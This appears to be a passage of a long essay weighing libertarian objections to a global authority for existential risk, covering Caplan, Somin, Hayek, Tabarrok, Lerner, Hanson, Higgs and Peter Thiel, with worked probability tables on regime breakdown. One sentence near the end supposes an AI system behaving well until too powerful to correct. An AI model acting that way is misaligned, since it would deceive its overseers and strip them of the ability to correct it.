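In a footnote, Caplan reports an exchange with Bostrom, who had suggested that a democratic world government might protect humanity from a totalitarian one better than the present division into states does. Caplan answers that any major move towards world government will happen democratically or not at all, so the first world government would be a democracy anyway. It would then have at least a modest probability of becoming totalitarian, with no free country left as a safety valve.

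Bostrom had also described an undemocratic route, in which a country uses a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan finds it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Scher and colleagues' estimate of an American lead of about six months partly supports him, though even that might be enough if superintelligence is as powerful as they fear. In that case, a world without a common authority could also end in a world tyranny, and Caplan would have to show that this is less likely than the corruption of a democratic world government, which his footnote does not attempt.

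### Somin on exit, ignorance and nuclear weapons

Caplan focuses on why a world tyranny would last, while Somin is more concerned with how a democratic world government might become tyrannical and what people would lose even if it did not.

The first thing people would lose under a world government is the ability to escape it by moving. Somin considers voting with one's feet better than voting at the ballot box, because a single vote almost never decides an election, while a person who moves to another country gets a different government. People thinking of moving therefore have good reason to learn about their options, and voters have little. He admits that a world government might increase movement by abolishing national barriers to migration, which would let people choose between regions on any matter left to regional governments. But he points out that many governments tolerate or enforce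 internal barriers to movement. Under the present system, many of those who most need to leave their country cannot get permission to settle anywhere else, so a world government would take away a right they can seldom use.

National governments also compete for investors and skilled workers, which limits how badly they can treat them, and they copy one another's successes. Somin adds that the West's example helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and that the democratisation of Spain and Portugal probably encouraged Latin America to follow in the 1980s and 1990s. Caplan's argument is similar, but in Somin's account the example also influences ordinary people.

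Somin's next worry is rational ignorance. Because one vote has so little chance of changing the result, most people sensibly spend little time learning about politics. He cites American voters who cannot name the three branches of their federal government, and asks how well they would understand the problems of Africa or China. Demagogues could exploit this ignorance to take power. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a voter in a large country already has almost no chance of deciding an election, and a still smaller chance would hardly reduce the incentive to learn. Voters would have more to learn, however, which would be a serious problem under a world government that did everything national governments do now, and a smaller one under a government with only a few tasks.

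Somin doubts that a federal constitution would keep those tasks few, because crises create demands for central action and politicians often ignore the division of powers when it suits their party.

Somin also thinks a world government might make nuclear weapons more dangerous. Since 1945, fear of retaliation has done much to prevent their use. A world government with the only nuclear arsenal would have no retaliation to fear, and if it became a tyranny it might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Bashar Assad in Syria have already used weapons of mass destruction against internal opponents, and Somin thinks fear of foreign intervention restrains such rulers to some extent. His examples also show how weak that restraint can be. Stalin and Mao killed on a far larger scale without nuclear weapons, and no other state stopped them. The monopoly would matter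 most to a province that wanted to secede, because it could never deter the central government. These risks have to be weighed against the danger of nuclear war between states, which the monopoly would remove.

### Whether a constitution or a narrow mandate would help

When Caplan summarised his chapter on Econlib (2005), an economics website, a reader named Herb Kahler defended a planned, democratic world federation. He said its constitution would balance the institutions against one another, and it would have police but no established military for a despot to capture. A despot also could not demand emergency powers against a foreign enemy, as Hitler did, because there would be no foreigners. Another reader, James, replied that governments already ignore constitutional limits on their power and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave.

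Kahler is right that foreign enemies are useful to dictators. Orwell made the same point about his three warring states, which propped one another up. But a government can find enemies at home too. Caplan notes that the Soviet Union directed most of its atrocities at its own citizens, in the name of defeating internal enemies such as rich peasants.

Two stronger safeguards would be to let member states keep their own armies and to give them a right to secede. Either would restore some of what Caplan and Somin fear losing, but it would also weaken the federation's power to prevent a catastrophe. A state that wanted to build a forbidden weapon could use its right to leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its army could then keep inspectors out. It is therefore hard to design a world authority that is both strong enough for a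 world with easy nukes and easy to escape if it goes wrong.

Caplan doubts that a global body would keep to a single task, such as preventing the development of superintelligence, even if that is all its advocates want. He imagines a treaty that creates a "Global Environmental Protection Agency", with economic pressure on states that refuse to join. Since environmental policy affects the whole economy, an agency strong enough to succeed would end up running much of its members' domestic policy and might eventually become a political union. His precedent is the European Economic Community, which became the European Union.

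The European Economic Community is an imperfect precedent, because its founding treaty of 1957 already included the aim of an "ever closer union" among the peoples of Europe, and Britain was later able to leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a more relevant example, because it deals with a dangerous technology. It was also founded in 1957 and is still an inspectorate, which shows that bodies with narrow mandates do not always grow into governments.

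A narrow mandate can still require very broad powers. Bostrom's single task of preventing the very worst outcomes could require watching everyone on earth, whereas the draft treaty on superintelligence focuses on chips and researchers. A libertarian should therefore ask what a global body could do to people, as well as how many purposes it has.

### How a small yearly risk accumulates

Somin argues that even a small chance of dictatorship becomes a large one if a world government lasts long enough. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of succumbing to dictatorship in any given year, and says this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. An earlier version in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) gives the same figure.

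Somin's figure is wrong because he gave the probability of escaping dictatorship as the probability of falling into it. If the chance each year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one fall into dictatorship within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance that democracy survives for a hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of dictatorship is therefore about 63 per cent, which is considerably worse for world government than the figure he used.

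| Yearly risk of dictatorship | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01 per cent | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Somin offers 1 per cent only as an illustration. He thinks the true risk could be higher, because most of the world's people have never lived in a stable democracy or have done so only briefly. The table assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If democratic habits strengthened over time, so that the yearly risk began at 1 per cent and halved every 25 years, the total risk would never exceed about 31 per cent.

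Uncertainty about the true rate also matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the constitution is sound, with no risk, or fragile, with a risk of 2 per cent a year. The risk in the first year is again 1 per cent on average, but the risk over a century is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the annual risk were known to be 1 per cent. The years are no longer independent, because each year of survival is some evidence that the constitution is sound.

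Regimes tend to fall in waves. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) found that between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's regimes broke down in any given year between 1880 and the First World War, compared with about 20 per cent in 1848. For a single state, this clustering makes little difference to the total risk of breakdown over a long period. A risk of 10 per cent in one year out of every ten, and none in the other nine, comes to 65 per cent over a century. But in a world of many states, most regimes survive even a terrible year, whereas a world government would have no other regimes alongside it to survive if it fell.

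The calculation leaves out how long the dictatorship would last. Suppose that a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and that a dictatorship had a 2.5 per cent chance of becoming a democracy again. In the long run the world would spend two-sevenths of its time under dictatorship. That would be terrible, but no dictatorship would be permanent. If nothing could end the dictatorship, that share would approach 100 per cent. Somin's fear of a permanent tyranny therefore depends on Caplan's claim that nothing could end a world dictatorship.

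### How dictatorships have ended

Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people in *New Data Set* (2014). They define a regime by its rules about who can lead and who influences policy, so Iran's monarchy and the Islamic Republic that replaced it count as two. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes were the most fragile. About 13 per cent of them failed each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies.

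More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so an unbroken period of dictatorship usually lasts longer than any one regime. On one common measure of democracy, the median period is 28 years, which roughly matches the 2.5 per cent in the example above. These figures cover autocracies of all kinds, few of which were totalitarian in Caplan's sense.

Many of these regimes fell without a foreign army. Djuve and colleagues cover a longer period, from 1789 to 2016, and more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. Coups ended the most regimes, and many others ended when their own leaders changed the system, for example by allowing more political freedom. War between states and foreign intervention were less common, but each ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. A coup could still overthrow a world government, even though there would be no foreign army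 to do so.

Svolik (2012) explains why coups are a persistent danger. A dictator has to control the population and also share power with an elite that may turn against him. A world dictator would face both problems even without neighbours, although Caplan's loyalty tests might reduce the second. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s did so in military coups. By the decade before 2012, the share had fallen below 10 per cent, while revolts had become more important.

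A world tyranny might survive the overthrow of many tyrants, because a coup usually replaces one dictator with another. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed only 10 per cent of successful coups, compared with 45 per cent of the revolts that toppled a leader. Geddes and colleagues found that regimes that lost power through elections or changed their own rules gave way to democracy almost three-quarters of the time, compared with less than a fifth of the time for those removed by force.

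Dictators also make mistakes. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that theories in which rulers deliberately give up power help explain at most about a third of them. In many of the others, rulers' own errors brought about democracy. This is encouraging because a world dictator would make mistakes too. A regime can avoid promoting sceptics more easily than it can avoid promoting people who miscalculate, and Caplan observes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news to their leaders.

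The evidence on economic growth also counts somewhat against Caplan, who expects a world tyranny to benefit from stagnation. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down when growth was slow or negative. Caplan could answer that few of the regimes they studied were totalitarian, and that communist rule survived severe famines. But a stagnant world government would still have less money to pay the soldiers and officials it depended on.

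All of these regimes had neighbours, and even a coup may depend on foreign help. The United States backed the Iranian coup of 1953. Foreign governments have also kept dictators in power. Geddes and colleagues link the prevalence of party and military dictatorships during the Cold War to American and Soviet support. A world dictator would have no foreign patron, and his opponents would have nowhere abroad to flee. Nobody can measure which loss would matter more, because there has never been a state without neighbours.

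A world tyranny might also end by breaking up. Of the 16 communist states in 1988, five survived with their old regimes in power and five became democracies. Another five, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, ceased to exist within a few years. Of the new states that emerged, 12 became democracies at once, though two of those democracies did not last, and nine became autocracies. The Soviet government had thousands of nuclear weapons but used none to stop its republics from leaving, although a leader like Stalin might have behaved differently. If a world state broke up in this way, its provinces would become separate countries, and people could again compare them and try to move between them.

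## The objection that a single authority would decide badly and stop progress

Unlike the fear of tyranny, this objection applies even if a world authority always held free elections and its officials meant well. They might still do great harm by misjudging a danger or forbidding the research that would have removed it, and no other government would be trying a different policy that could reveal the mistake.

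### The knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek set out the knowledge problem in 1945 as an argument against central planning. The facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, who could not pass them all on even if they wanted to. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes his living by knowing which ships are about to sail half empty. A ministry could not collect such facts before the ships left. Prices let people respond to facts they never learn. When a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them have heard of the mine.

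Regulators of dangerous technology would need facts that are just as scattered, and some that nobody has yet. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, gives the example of quantum mechanics in his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022). If a nuclear war ever kills billions of people, quantum mechanics will have been a terrible discovery, but nobody could have known that at the time. A ban may also mainly stop the peaceful uses of a technology. Bostrom wants to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make both nuclear power and nuclear weapons cheaper. Tabarrok expects companies such as General Electric would obey a ban but North Korea would not.

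Hayek's argument is weaker against a ban than against a planned economy, because forbidding one kind of experiment takes far less knowledge than running every factory. Prices are also not much of an alternative here because, as Tabarrok accepts, the price of a product leaves out the danger it creates for bystanders. The draft treaty on superintelligence avoids much of the knowledge problem because inspectors can measure computation, but its limits would also forbid many harmless systems.

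### Capture by interest groups

Even officials who knew the right policy might not adopt it. Economists who study politics have long observed that a small group with a lot to gain from a policy will lobby harder than a large public whose members each lose a little. Tabarrok points to farm subsidies, which almost every country pays even though they are wasteful and polluting. Few countries have a national carbon tax, and many subsidise fossil fuels. These governments already have the power to do better within their own borders, so he sees no reason to think a world government would do better merely because it had more power.

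He thinks a world government might do worse, because it could spread the cost of a favour over more people. A subsidy of 8 billion dollars a year, shared by eighty companies, would give each company 100 million dollars and cost each person on earth about one dollar, so hardly anyone would campaign against it. James Madison made the opposite case for large republics in 1787, arguing that they contain so many competing interests that no single one can easily form a majority. His argument is weaker against lobbies, because they seldom need a majority to get what they want.

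Tabarrok expects AI regulation to favour military projects and large companies, which benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. National regulators are open to the same pressure, but a newcomer shut out of one country can currently set up in another.

### Losing the chance to compare policies

In the spring of 2020, Denmark and Norway closed their primary schools to slow the spread of COVID-19, and Sweden kept its own open, so researchers could compare the results. If one authority had made the rule for the whole world, they would have had much less to compare. A world authority could try different rules in different regions, but its officials would choose the trials and might avoid any that could embarrass them.

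Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, makes the fullest case for keeping humanity's responses to existential threats separate. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, takes his title from the biblical story in which God stops people from building a tower to the heavens by giving them different languages. He thinks the division was good for them. One of his reasons is groupthink, the tendency to adopt what seems to be the group's general opinion. For example, in 1983 a CIA analyst who thought the Soviet Union might soon collapse wrote a memorandum listing its falling birth rate, failing economy and weakening hold on its satellites. Few of his colleagues agreed with him. Lerner says that analysts tend to be rewarded for telling superiors what they want to hear, and that dissenters often leave before events prove them right. The example also shows that a large central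 agency can contain dissent, although its leaders may ignore it.

Lerner also appeals to redundancy, which engineers use to make machines safer. If three independent systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, and any one of them is enough, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But it is difficult to make systems truly independent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had more than one rubber seal at each joint of its booster rockets, but freezing weather affected all the seals in the same way, and the shuttle broke up shortly after launch in 1986. States that rely on the same scientific advice could also fail together. Lerner proposes dividing the work among groups with different cultures and assumptions, which separate countries provide more naturally than departments of one organisation.

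Lerner also thinks that nations act more decisively, because it is clear who is responsible. NASA, which answers to the US Congress, has done most of the work of finding dangerous asteroids, and Lerner doubts that anyone would want a United Nations committee to divert one. His other main example, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb, is a poor model of accountability, because most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Dufek's *Why a World State Is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense* reaches the opposite conclusion about asteroids. A country that only partly diverted an asteroid could move the impact from its own territory to another country's, which is one difficulty for Lerner's view.

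National rivalry can also produce progress, as it did when the United States raced the Soviet Union to the moon. But the same rivalry led both countries to build large arsenals of nuclear missiles. Lerner's argument is strongest when states compete to find a defence, and much weaker when the technology they compete to build is itself the danger.

### Thierer's case against precaution

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies a similar argument to AI. He contrasts the precautionary principle, under which developers need a regulator's approval before releasing a technology, with what he calls permissionless innovation, under which they may release it unless there is a specific reason to stop them. Some legal scholars have proposed treating AI systems as unlawful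 by default, so developers would have to show a system was harmless before using it.

Thierer objects that refusing to permit a technology does harm that is hard to see. Nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt system would have diagnosed, or the workers whom an unfounded company would have hired. Refusals also prevent people from learning by trial and error. He cites historians who blame regulation for slowing this process in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States. He therefore thinks that sweeping controls on AI could create existential risks by depriving people of technologies that would have protected them from existing dangers.

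Thierer accepts that precaution may be right for particular uses of AI that pose serious risks, and gives the example of widespread automated policing with facial recognition. This exception fits libertarian views because it protects people from the state. But a regulator could apply the same reasoning to a system that might help someone make a pathogen, and Thierer's general argument about the hidden downsides of precaution does not show which of the two deserves more of it. For most problems, he expects governments, companies and professional bodies to improvise solutions while constantly talking to one another. He considers a global regulator unwise and unlikely to work.

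### Progress as a source of antidotes

Tabarrok's essay explains why faster progress might make the world safer, a step that Thierer mostly leaves implicit. He considers what would follow if Bostrom's hypothesis were false and if it were true. If it is false, the urn of possible inventions contains no black balls, and the main reason for restricting technology or political liberty disappears. The case for both remains, since technology has greatly improved human life on average and political liberty encourages it.

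If the hypothesis is true, Tabarrok thinks liberty and rapid progress may still be the best policy, provided that each dangerous technology has an antidote. Cheap vaccines, better masks or a genetically strengthened immune system might each defeat an engineered virus. The outcome then depends on the order in which inventions arrive. In his simplest example, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. Drawing one at a time carries an even chance of getting the black ball first, while drawing both at once is safe. Refusing to draw leaves humanity stuck until a natural disaster ends it. Even drawing one at a time would be better on average than never drawing if a civilisation that survived it lasted more than twice as long as one that never drew.

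The same reasoning applies to a larger urn with ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball has a 50 per cent chance of coming out in an earlier draw than the antidote. That chance falls to 44 per cent if they draw two at a time, and to 28 per cent if they draw five. Having more researchers therefore helps, and so does speed. If an antidote would have come twenty years after the danger, doubling the pace of all research cuts the dangerous period to ten years.

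A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Tabarrok published the essay, objected that discovering an antidote is not enough, because a killer needs to release a virus only once while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok answered that the result depends on relative costs, and that a virus costing its maker $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. He defines an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to defeat the danger if both arrive together. This definition makes his argument valid, but the argument then depends on whether such antidotes exist. He thinks they almost certainly do, because people have made perhaps 500 million inventions without drawing a black ball, so harmless inventions must vastly outnumber dangerous ones. But that does not mean that any of the harmless ones would stop a particular virus.

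A calculation in Tabarrok's own appendix is awkward for anyone who wants to speed everything up. Humanity's survival so far is compatible with a 99.993 per cent chance of getting safely through each batch of 100,000 inventions. If that chance stayed the same and people were making 3 billion inventions a year by 2200, they would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving that year. Tabarrok notes that people who had reached 2200 would have good evidence that the true risk was lower. But they would have that evidence only after taking the risk.

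### Why Tabarrok thinks a global government would raise the risk

The second half of the essay is about the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a recording device. Tabarrok grants that sure protection against every black ball would be worth a great loss of liberty, but he argues that a global surveillance state would not provide it and would increase existential risk overall.

The government would have to stay in power for centuries to prevent disasters for that long. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, where agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as power. Tabarrok therefore expects the government to crush dissent and to hold back harmless technologies as well as dangerous ones. New industries create new elites, such as the European merchants and manufacturers who began to demand a share of the landowners' power. Officials who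 feared such rivals could always justify holding back new industries by saying that they were preventing a catastrophe.

The rulers of a world government would still want some technologies, including weapons that nobody else had, such as the nuclear arsenal that Bostrom considers leaving to a global institution. They would also need AI to run the surveillance, and Tabarrok finds it bizarre to reduce existential risk by connecting an AI system to armed officers and to cameras on every person. He predicts that such a government would search for what Bostrom calls "black balls", technologies that could destroy civilization, while preventing other people from developing antidotes.

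This part of the argument shows that the danger is serious, but not that it exceeds the danger the surveillance would remove. Tabarrok gives no probability for either danger. He is less hostile to modest forms of global governance. He thinks agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that an international body could safely do more to fund useful research, even if it chose projects at random.

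### What readers corrected

Several readers objected that Tabarrok had overstated Bostrom's claim. Tabarrok presents global surveillance as Bostrom's antidote to every danger, and suggests that Bostrom would require it even if the hypothesis had only a small chance of being true. One reader pointed out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, and otherwise says only that there is a considerable reason for it.

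Tabarrok conceded that his wording had been careless, though he had noted elsewhere in the essay that Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon all things considered. But he maintained that surveillance would be unnecessary even in the case of the pathogen, since good vaccines or masks would do. The reader correctly replied that Bostrom's example already assumes that such defences have failed, because a black ball by definition destroys civilisation by default. Tabarrok could have replied better by citing Bostrom's summary of his policy conclusions. Bostrom writes there that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require worldwide surveillance in real time, though he does not say that this protection would be worth the drawbacks.

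Another reader suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only during a dangerous period and could then end. Tabarrok answered that nobody has designed a government that would reliably give up such power.

### Hanson on decay, suicide and the settlement of space

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a world government is fairly likely eventually because people are so eager to decide their future together. He has long feared that it might decay, commit civilisational suicide, or prevent the settlement of other worlds.

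Companies and empires decay as well, but a world government would have no rivals to take over its work. Hanson explains the fear of suicide by imagining a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. For even a 50 per cent chance of living that long, the monthly risk must be below 0.07 per cent. A world government that lasted thousands of years would likewise have many chances to adopt a fatal idea.

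In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved. The movement hardly spread beyond the Xhosa, which shows how separate societies limit the damage from such mistakes. But governments change course less suddenly than Hanson's imaginary person. One of his readers observed that a new mood in the United States would have to last through several elections before its supporters controlled Congress. Another reader applied the yearly suicide rate for individuals, about 13 per 100,000, to a world government, and found that it would have almost a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand years.

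The third fear concerns the very long term. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson describes an entrenched and practically immortal government on Earth that stops anyone from colonising other stars. It would have a motive, because colonies could grow beyond its control and one day challenge it. It might also have respectable reasons. Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe* warns that a single rogue star system could do huge harm to all the others, for instance by racing to seize resources and wasting many of them in the process. It proposes local enforcement, because no one can keep order from another galaxy. If most of humanity's prospects lie in space, a permanent ban on leaving would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone on Earth lived comfortably.

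Hanson used to take some comfort in the incompetence of governments. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government do not seem able to manage a whole world, and that a world government of that kind probably would not last long. If he is right, people who expect a world authority to decide badly have less reason to fear that it would be permanent.

Hanson later worried that someone would make government competent. He has proposed futarchy, in which voters or their representatives choose a measurable goal and betting markets predict which policies would best achieve it. This partly addresses Hayek's knowledge problem, because people with scattered knowledge would have a reason to bet on it. A year before that post, Hanson had hoped that a large futarchy with the right goal might prevent civilisation from collapsing. He then realised he had overlooked the worst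 case, in which a world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at suppressing rivals while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Betting markets would have largely solved the knowledge problem, but the outcome would depend on whether voters had chosen the right goal.

### Errors that nobody survives

Most of these arguments rely on trial and error, and defenders of a global authority have a powerful reply. People learn from an error only if somebody survives it. If Sweden and Norway try different school policies, the worse policy harms only one country, and both can learn from it. But variety is dangerous when ten countries are making decisions about a pathogen that could kill everyone, because the most reckless decision endangers all ten, however well the others choose.

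Having many independent decision-makers raises the chance of a fatal mistake just as it raises the chance of success. Lerner calculates that if ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If ten independent states each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly allowing a fatal experiment, the chance that at least one does so is also 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single authority equally prone to error. To bring the combined risk down to 10 per cent, each state would have to reduce its own risk to about 1 per cent.

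Humanity may need both to find a defence and to avoid the fatal experiment. The table still uses 10 per cent for each team and each decision, and treats them all as independent.

| Arrangement | Someone finds the defence | Nobody allows the fatal experiment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority with one team | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ten states, each with its own team and its own decision | 65% | 35% | 23% |
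| Ten teams, with one authority deciding on the experiment | 65% | 90% | 59% |

Ten separate states do better than an authority that centralises everything, which supports Lerner and Tabarrok. But they do much worse than an arrangement that leaves research free and centralises only the decision that could be fatal, so the best case for a global authority is for one limited to that decision.

The example favours the authority by having it decide only once. If the authority faced a new decision of this kind every decade, with the same 10 per cent risk each time, its chance of a fatal error within a century would also be 65 per cent. The example may also overstate the risk from separate states, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all ten relied on the same mistaken calculation, they would all be wrong together, and their combined risk would be close to 10 per cent. Shared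 errors like the one that destroyed *Challenger* therefore make separate states less dangerous when a single failure would be fatal, although they do harm when only one success is needed.

Libertarians can also answer that disasters usually give some warning. A pathogen able to kill everyone would probably follow others that killed fewer people, and ten states would have more chances to notice the danger than one. AI may be an exception if a system could behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to correct.

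The third arrangement also requires officials to recognise the fatal experiment in advance, so Hayek's problem applies again. If they were unsure and banned anything that looked similar, they might shut down some of the teams working on the defence. With only two of the ten teams left, the chance of finding the defence and avoiding the fatal experiment would fall from 59 to 17 per cent, which is worse than having no authority.

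## The objection that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated and expands state power

People would probably accept a world authority only if they were very afraid of something, so some critics are suspicious of the fear. They claim that emergencies enlarge the state and that the present alarm about technology is exaggerated. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other.

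### Higgs on crisis and the growth of government

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that in an emergency, Americans let the government do things they would normally not allow. When the emergency ends, the government gives up much of its new power but not all, so it starts the next emergency with more power than it had at the start of the last one. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, emergencies leave behind new agencies and taxes, and also a public more willing to accept big government. Higgs thought the change in attitudes mattered more.

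The First World War is one of his main cases. In 1914 the federal government spent less than 2 per cent of gross national product, according to Higgs's figures, reported by the Independent Institute. The top rate of income tax was 7 per cent, and 99 per cent of Americans paid no income tax. Higgs (2013) writes in *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* that by 1918 there were more than 5,000 agencies for mobilising the economy. The armed forces grew to four million, and the government drafted 72 per cent of those who joined after it declared war. The top rate of income tax rose to 77 per cent.

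Most of the agencies closed after the war, but taxes and spending did not return to their old levels. Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1914 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion a year in the later 1920s, still more than double the 1914 level after adjusting for inflation. The top tax rate fell only to about 25 per cent. Much of the extra spending went on veterans and interest on the war debt, which gave the government little new power. Higgs's better evidence is that later governments copied wartime institutions. During the Depression, Washington modelled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent public money to businesses, on the War Finance Corporation. In 1942 it created a labour board based on the one from the previous war, with authority to enforce its decisions by seizing factories.

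Higgs did not think a crisis was enough by itself to enlarge the government. In the depression of the 1890s, unemployment reached 18 per cent and unemployed men marched on Washington, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left it to local government and charity. Holcombe calculates that federal spending per person, in 1990 dollars, was about $80 in both 1870 and 1895. This exception makes Higgs's theory more believable as history but harder to test, because he can explain any crisis that did not enlarge the government by saying that people's beliefs were against it.

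The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world. Readers discussing this on Econlib (2014) could not agree on when Swedish spending began to rise faster. One reader suggested that most crises raise spending only temporarily and that the Great Depression was the exception. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff found little evidence of a ratchet in civilian spending after several American wars. Hall and Yonk (2025) report that the federal government had 1.9 million employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, but the population more than doubled in that time. State and local governments grew much faster. Higgs's defenders reply that such figures don't measure the most important change, which is that the government now does things people once thought the Constitution forbade.

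Higgs's theory gives libertarians a reason to doubt any promise that a global authority would be temporary. The proposed halt to superintelligence development could last for decades. By then its inspectors would have careers that depended on it, and governments might have found other uses for the files kept on researchers.

### Peter Thiel on Armageddon and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has a religious version of this warning. (Caplan had already warned, in secular terms, that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for a world government.)

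In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a tyrant who will rule the world shortly before it ends. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Thiel said the word can also refer to a type of ruler, such as Nero or Napoleon, or to a system, such as communism. A reader who does not believe in the prophecy can therefore take "Antichrist" to mean a world state with unlimited power, and most of the argument still makes sense.

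Thiel discusses two early twentieth-century stories, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charming man comes to rule the world. He thinks that neither writer explains convincingly how the man does it, and that nuclear weapons have since provided the explanation. If people believe that technology is about to kill everyone, he argues, they will submit to a ruler who talks constantly about Armageddon and promises "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Saint Paul's letters. His example of such thinking is *One World or None*, a 1946 film that called for worldwide control of atomic energy.

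In *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe find the same idea in the comic *Watchmen*. A billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, which frightens the United States and the Soviet Union into forming a world government.

Thiel thinks the question "One world or none?" is unfair because nobody would choose no world. He prefers to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", which presents both outcomes as disasters and encourages people to look for an alternative. He says little about what the alternative would be, and ends the essay by hoping for new miracles and new technologies.

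He also thinks that stopping science would be ruinous in itself. Without economic growth, one person can gain only if another loses, and Thiel expects politics in such a society to become nastier and eventually totalitarian. But growth does not reliably protect liberty, since Soviet industry grew quickly under Stalin. In four lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that he named Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". This is unfair to Bostrom, who opposes a general halt to technology. The draft treaty on superintelligence from an institute Yudkowsky co-founded would not stop science in general either.

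Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about the Antichrist more than about Armageddon because nobody else is worried about it. Neglect might be a reason to study a danger, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. The theologian Douglas Farrow also disputes the premise, writing in *Corrupting the Katechon* (Farrow 2026) that other people are talking about the subject.

Farrow was responding to *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), a second essay by Thiel and Wolfe, published in First Things. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. Thiel and Wolfe think he believed he was living in the end times, and they suggest he suspected the theologian Hans Küng of being the Antichrist. Küng wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), describes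 the essay's Antichrist as a regulator of technology and the climate. But the essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and does not discuss regulating it. Thiel's remarks about legionnaires come from the lectures.

### Where Thiel departs from libertarianism

Thiel's other important term is *katechon*, a Greek word for something that restrains. In Saint Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, it holds back the Antichrist until the proper time. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, applied the idea to empires. Farrow says that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) now argues against the view that Christians need a political power to protect them from a world government.

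This idea is awkward for a libertarian, because a state strong enough to stop a world government might also be strong enough to become one. Thiel accepts this, and in the lectures he called the United States the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. He complained of "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the CIA for acting independently of the State Department during the Cold War. He told the Hoover Institution that people who do not believe in free trade should always negotiate trade treaties, whereas Somin regards free trade as part of liberty. Thiel is closer to other libertarians when he attacks tax treaties and financial surveillance, which he says have made it impossible for American citizens to escape taxation.

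### Whether profit or power discredits a belief

Lichtenberg finds Thiel's theory suspiciously convenient, because it lets Thiel condemn the people who would regulate his investments. He says Palantir's business depends on light regulation of surveillance and the AI companies around Thiel benefit from permissive rules. He accepts that the theology may be sincere but thinks it rules out debate, since nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with someone who considers it the work of the Antichrist.

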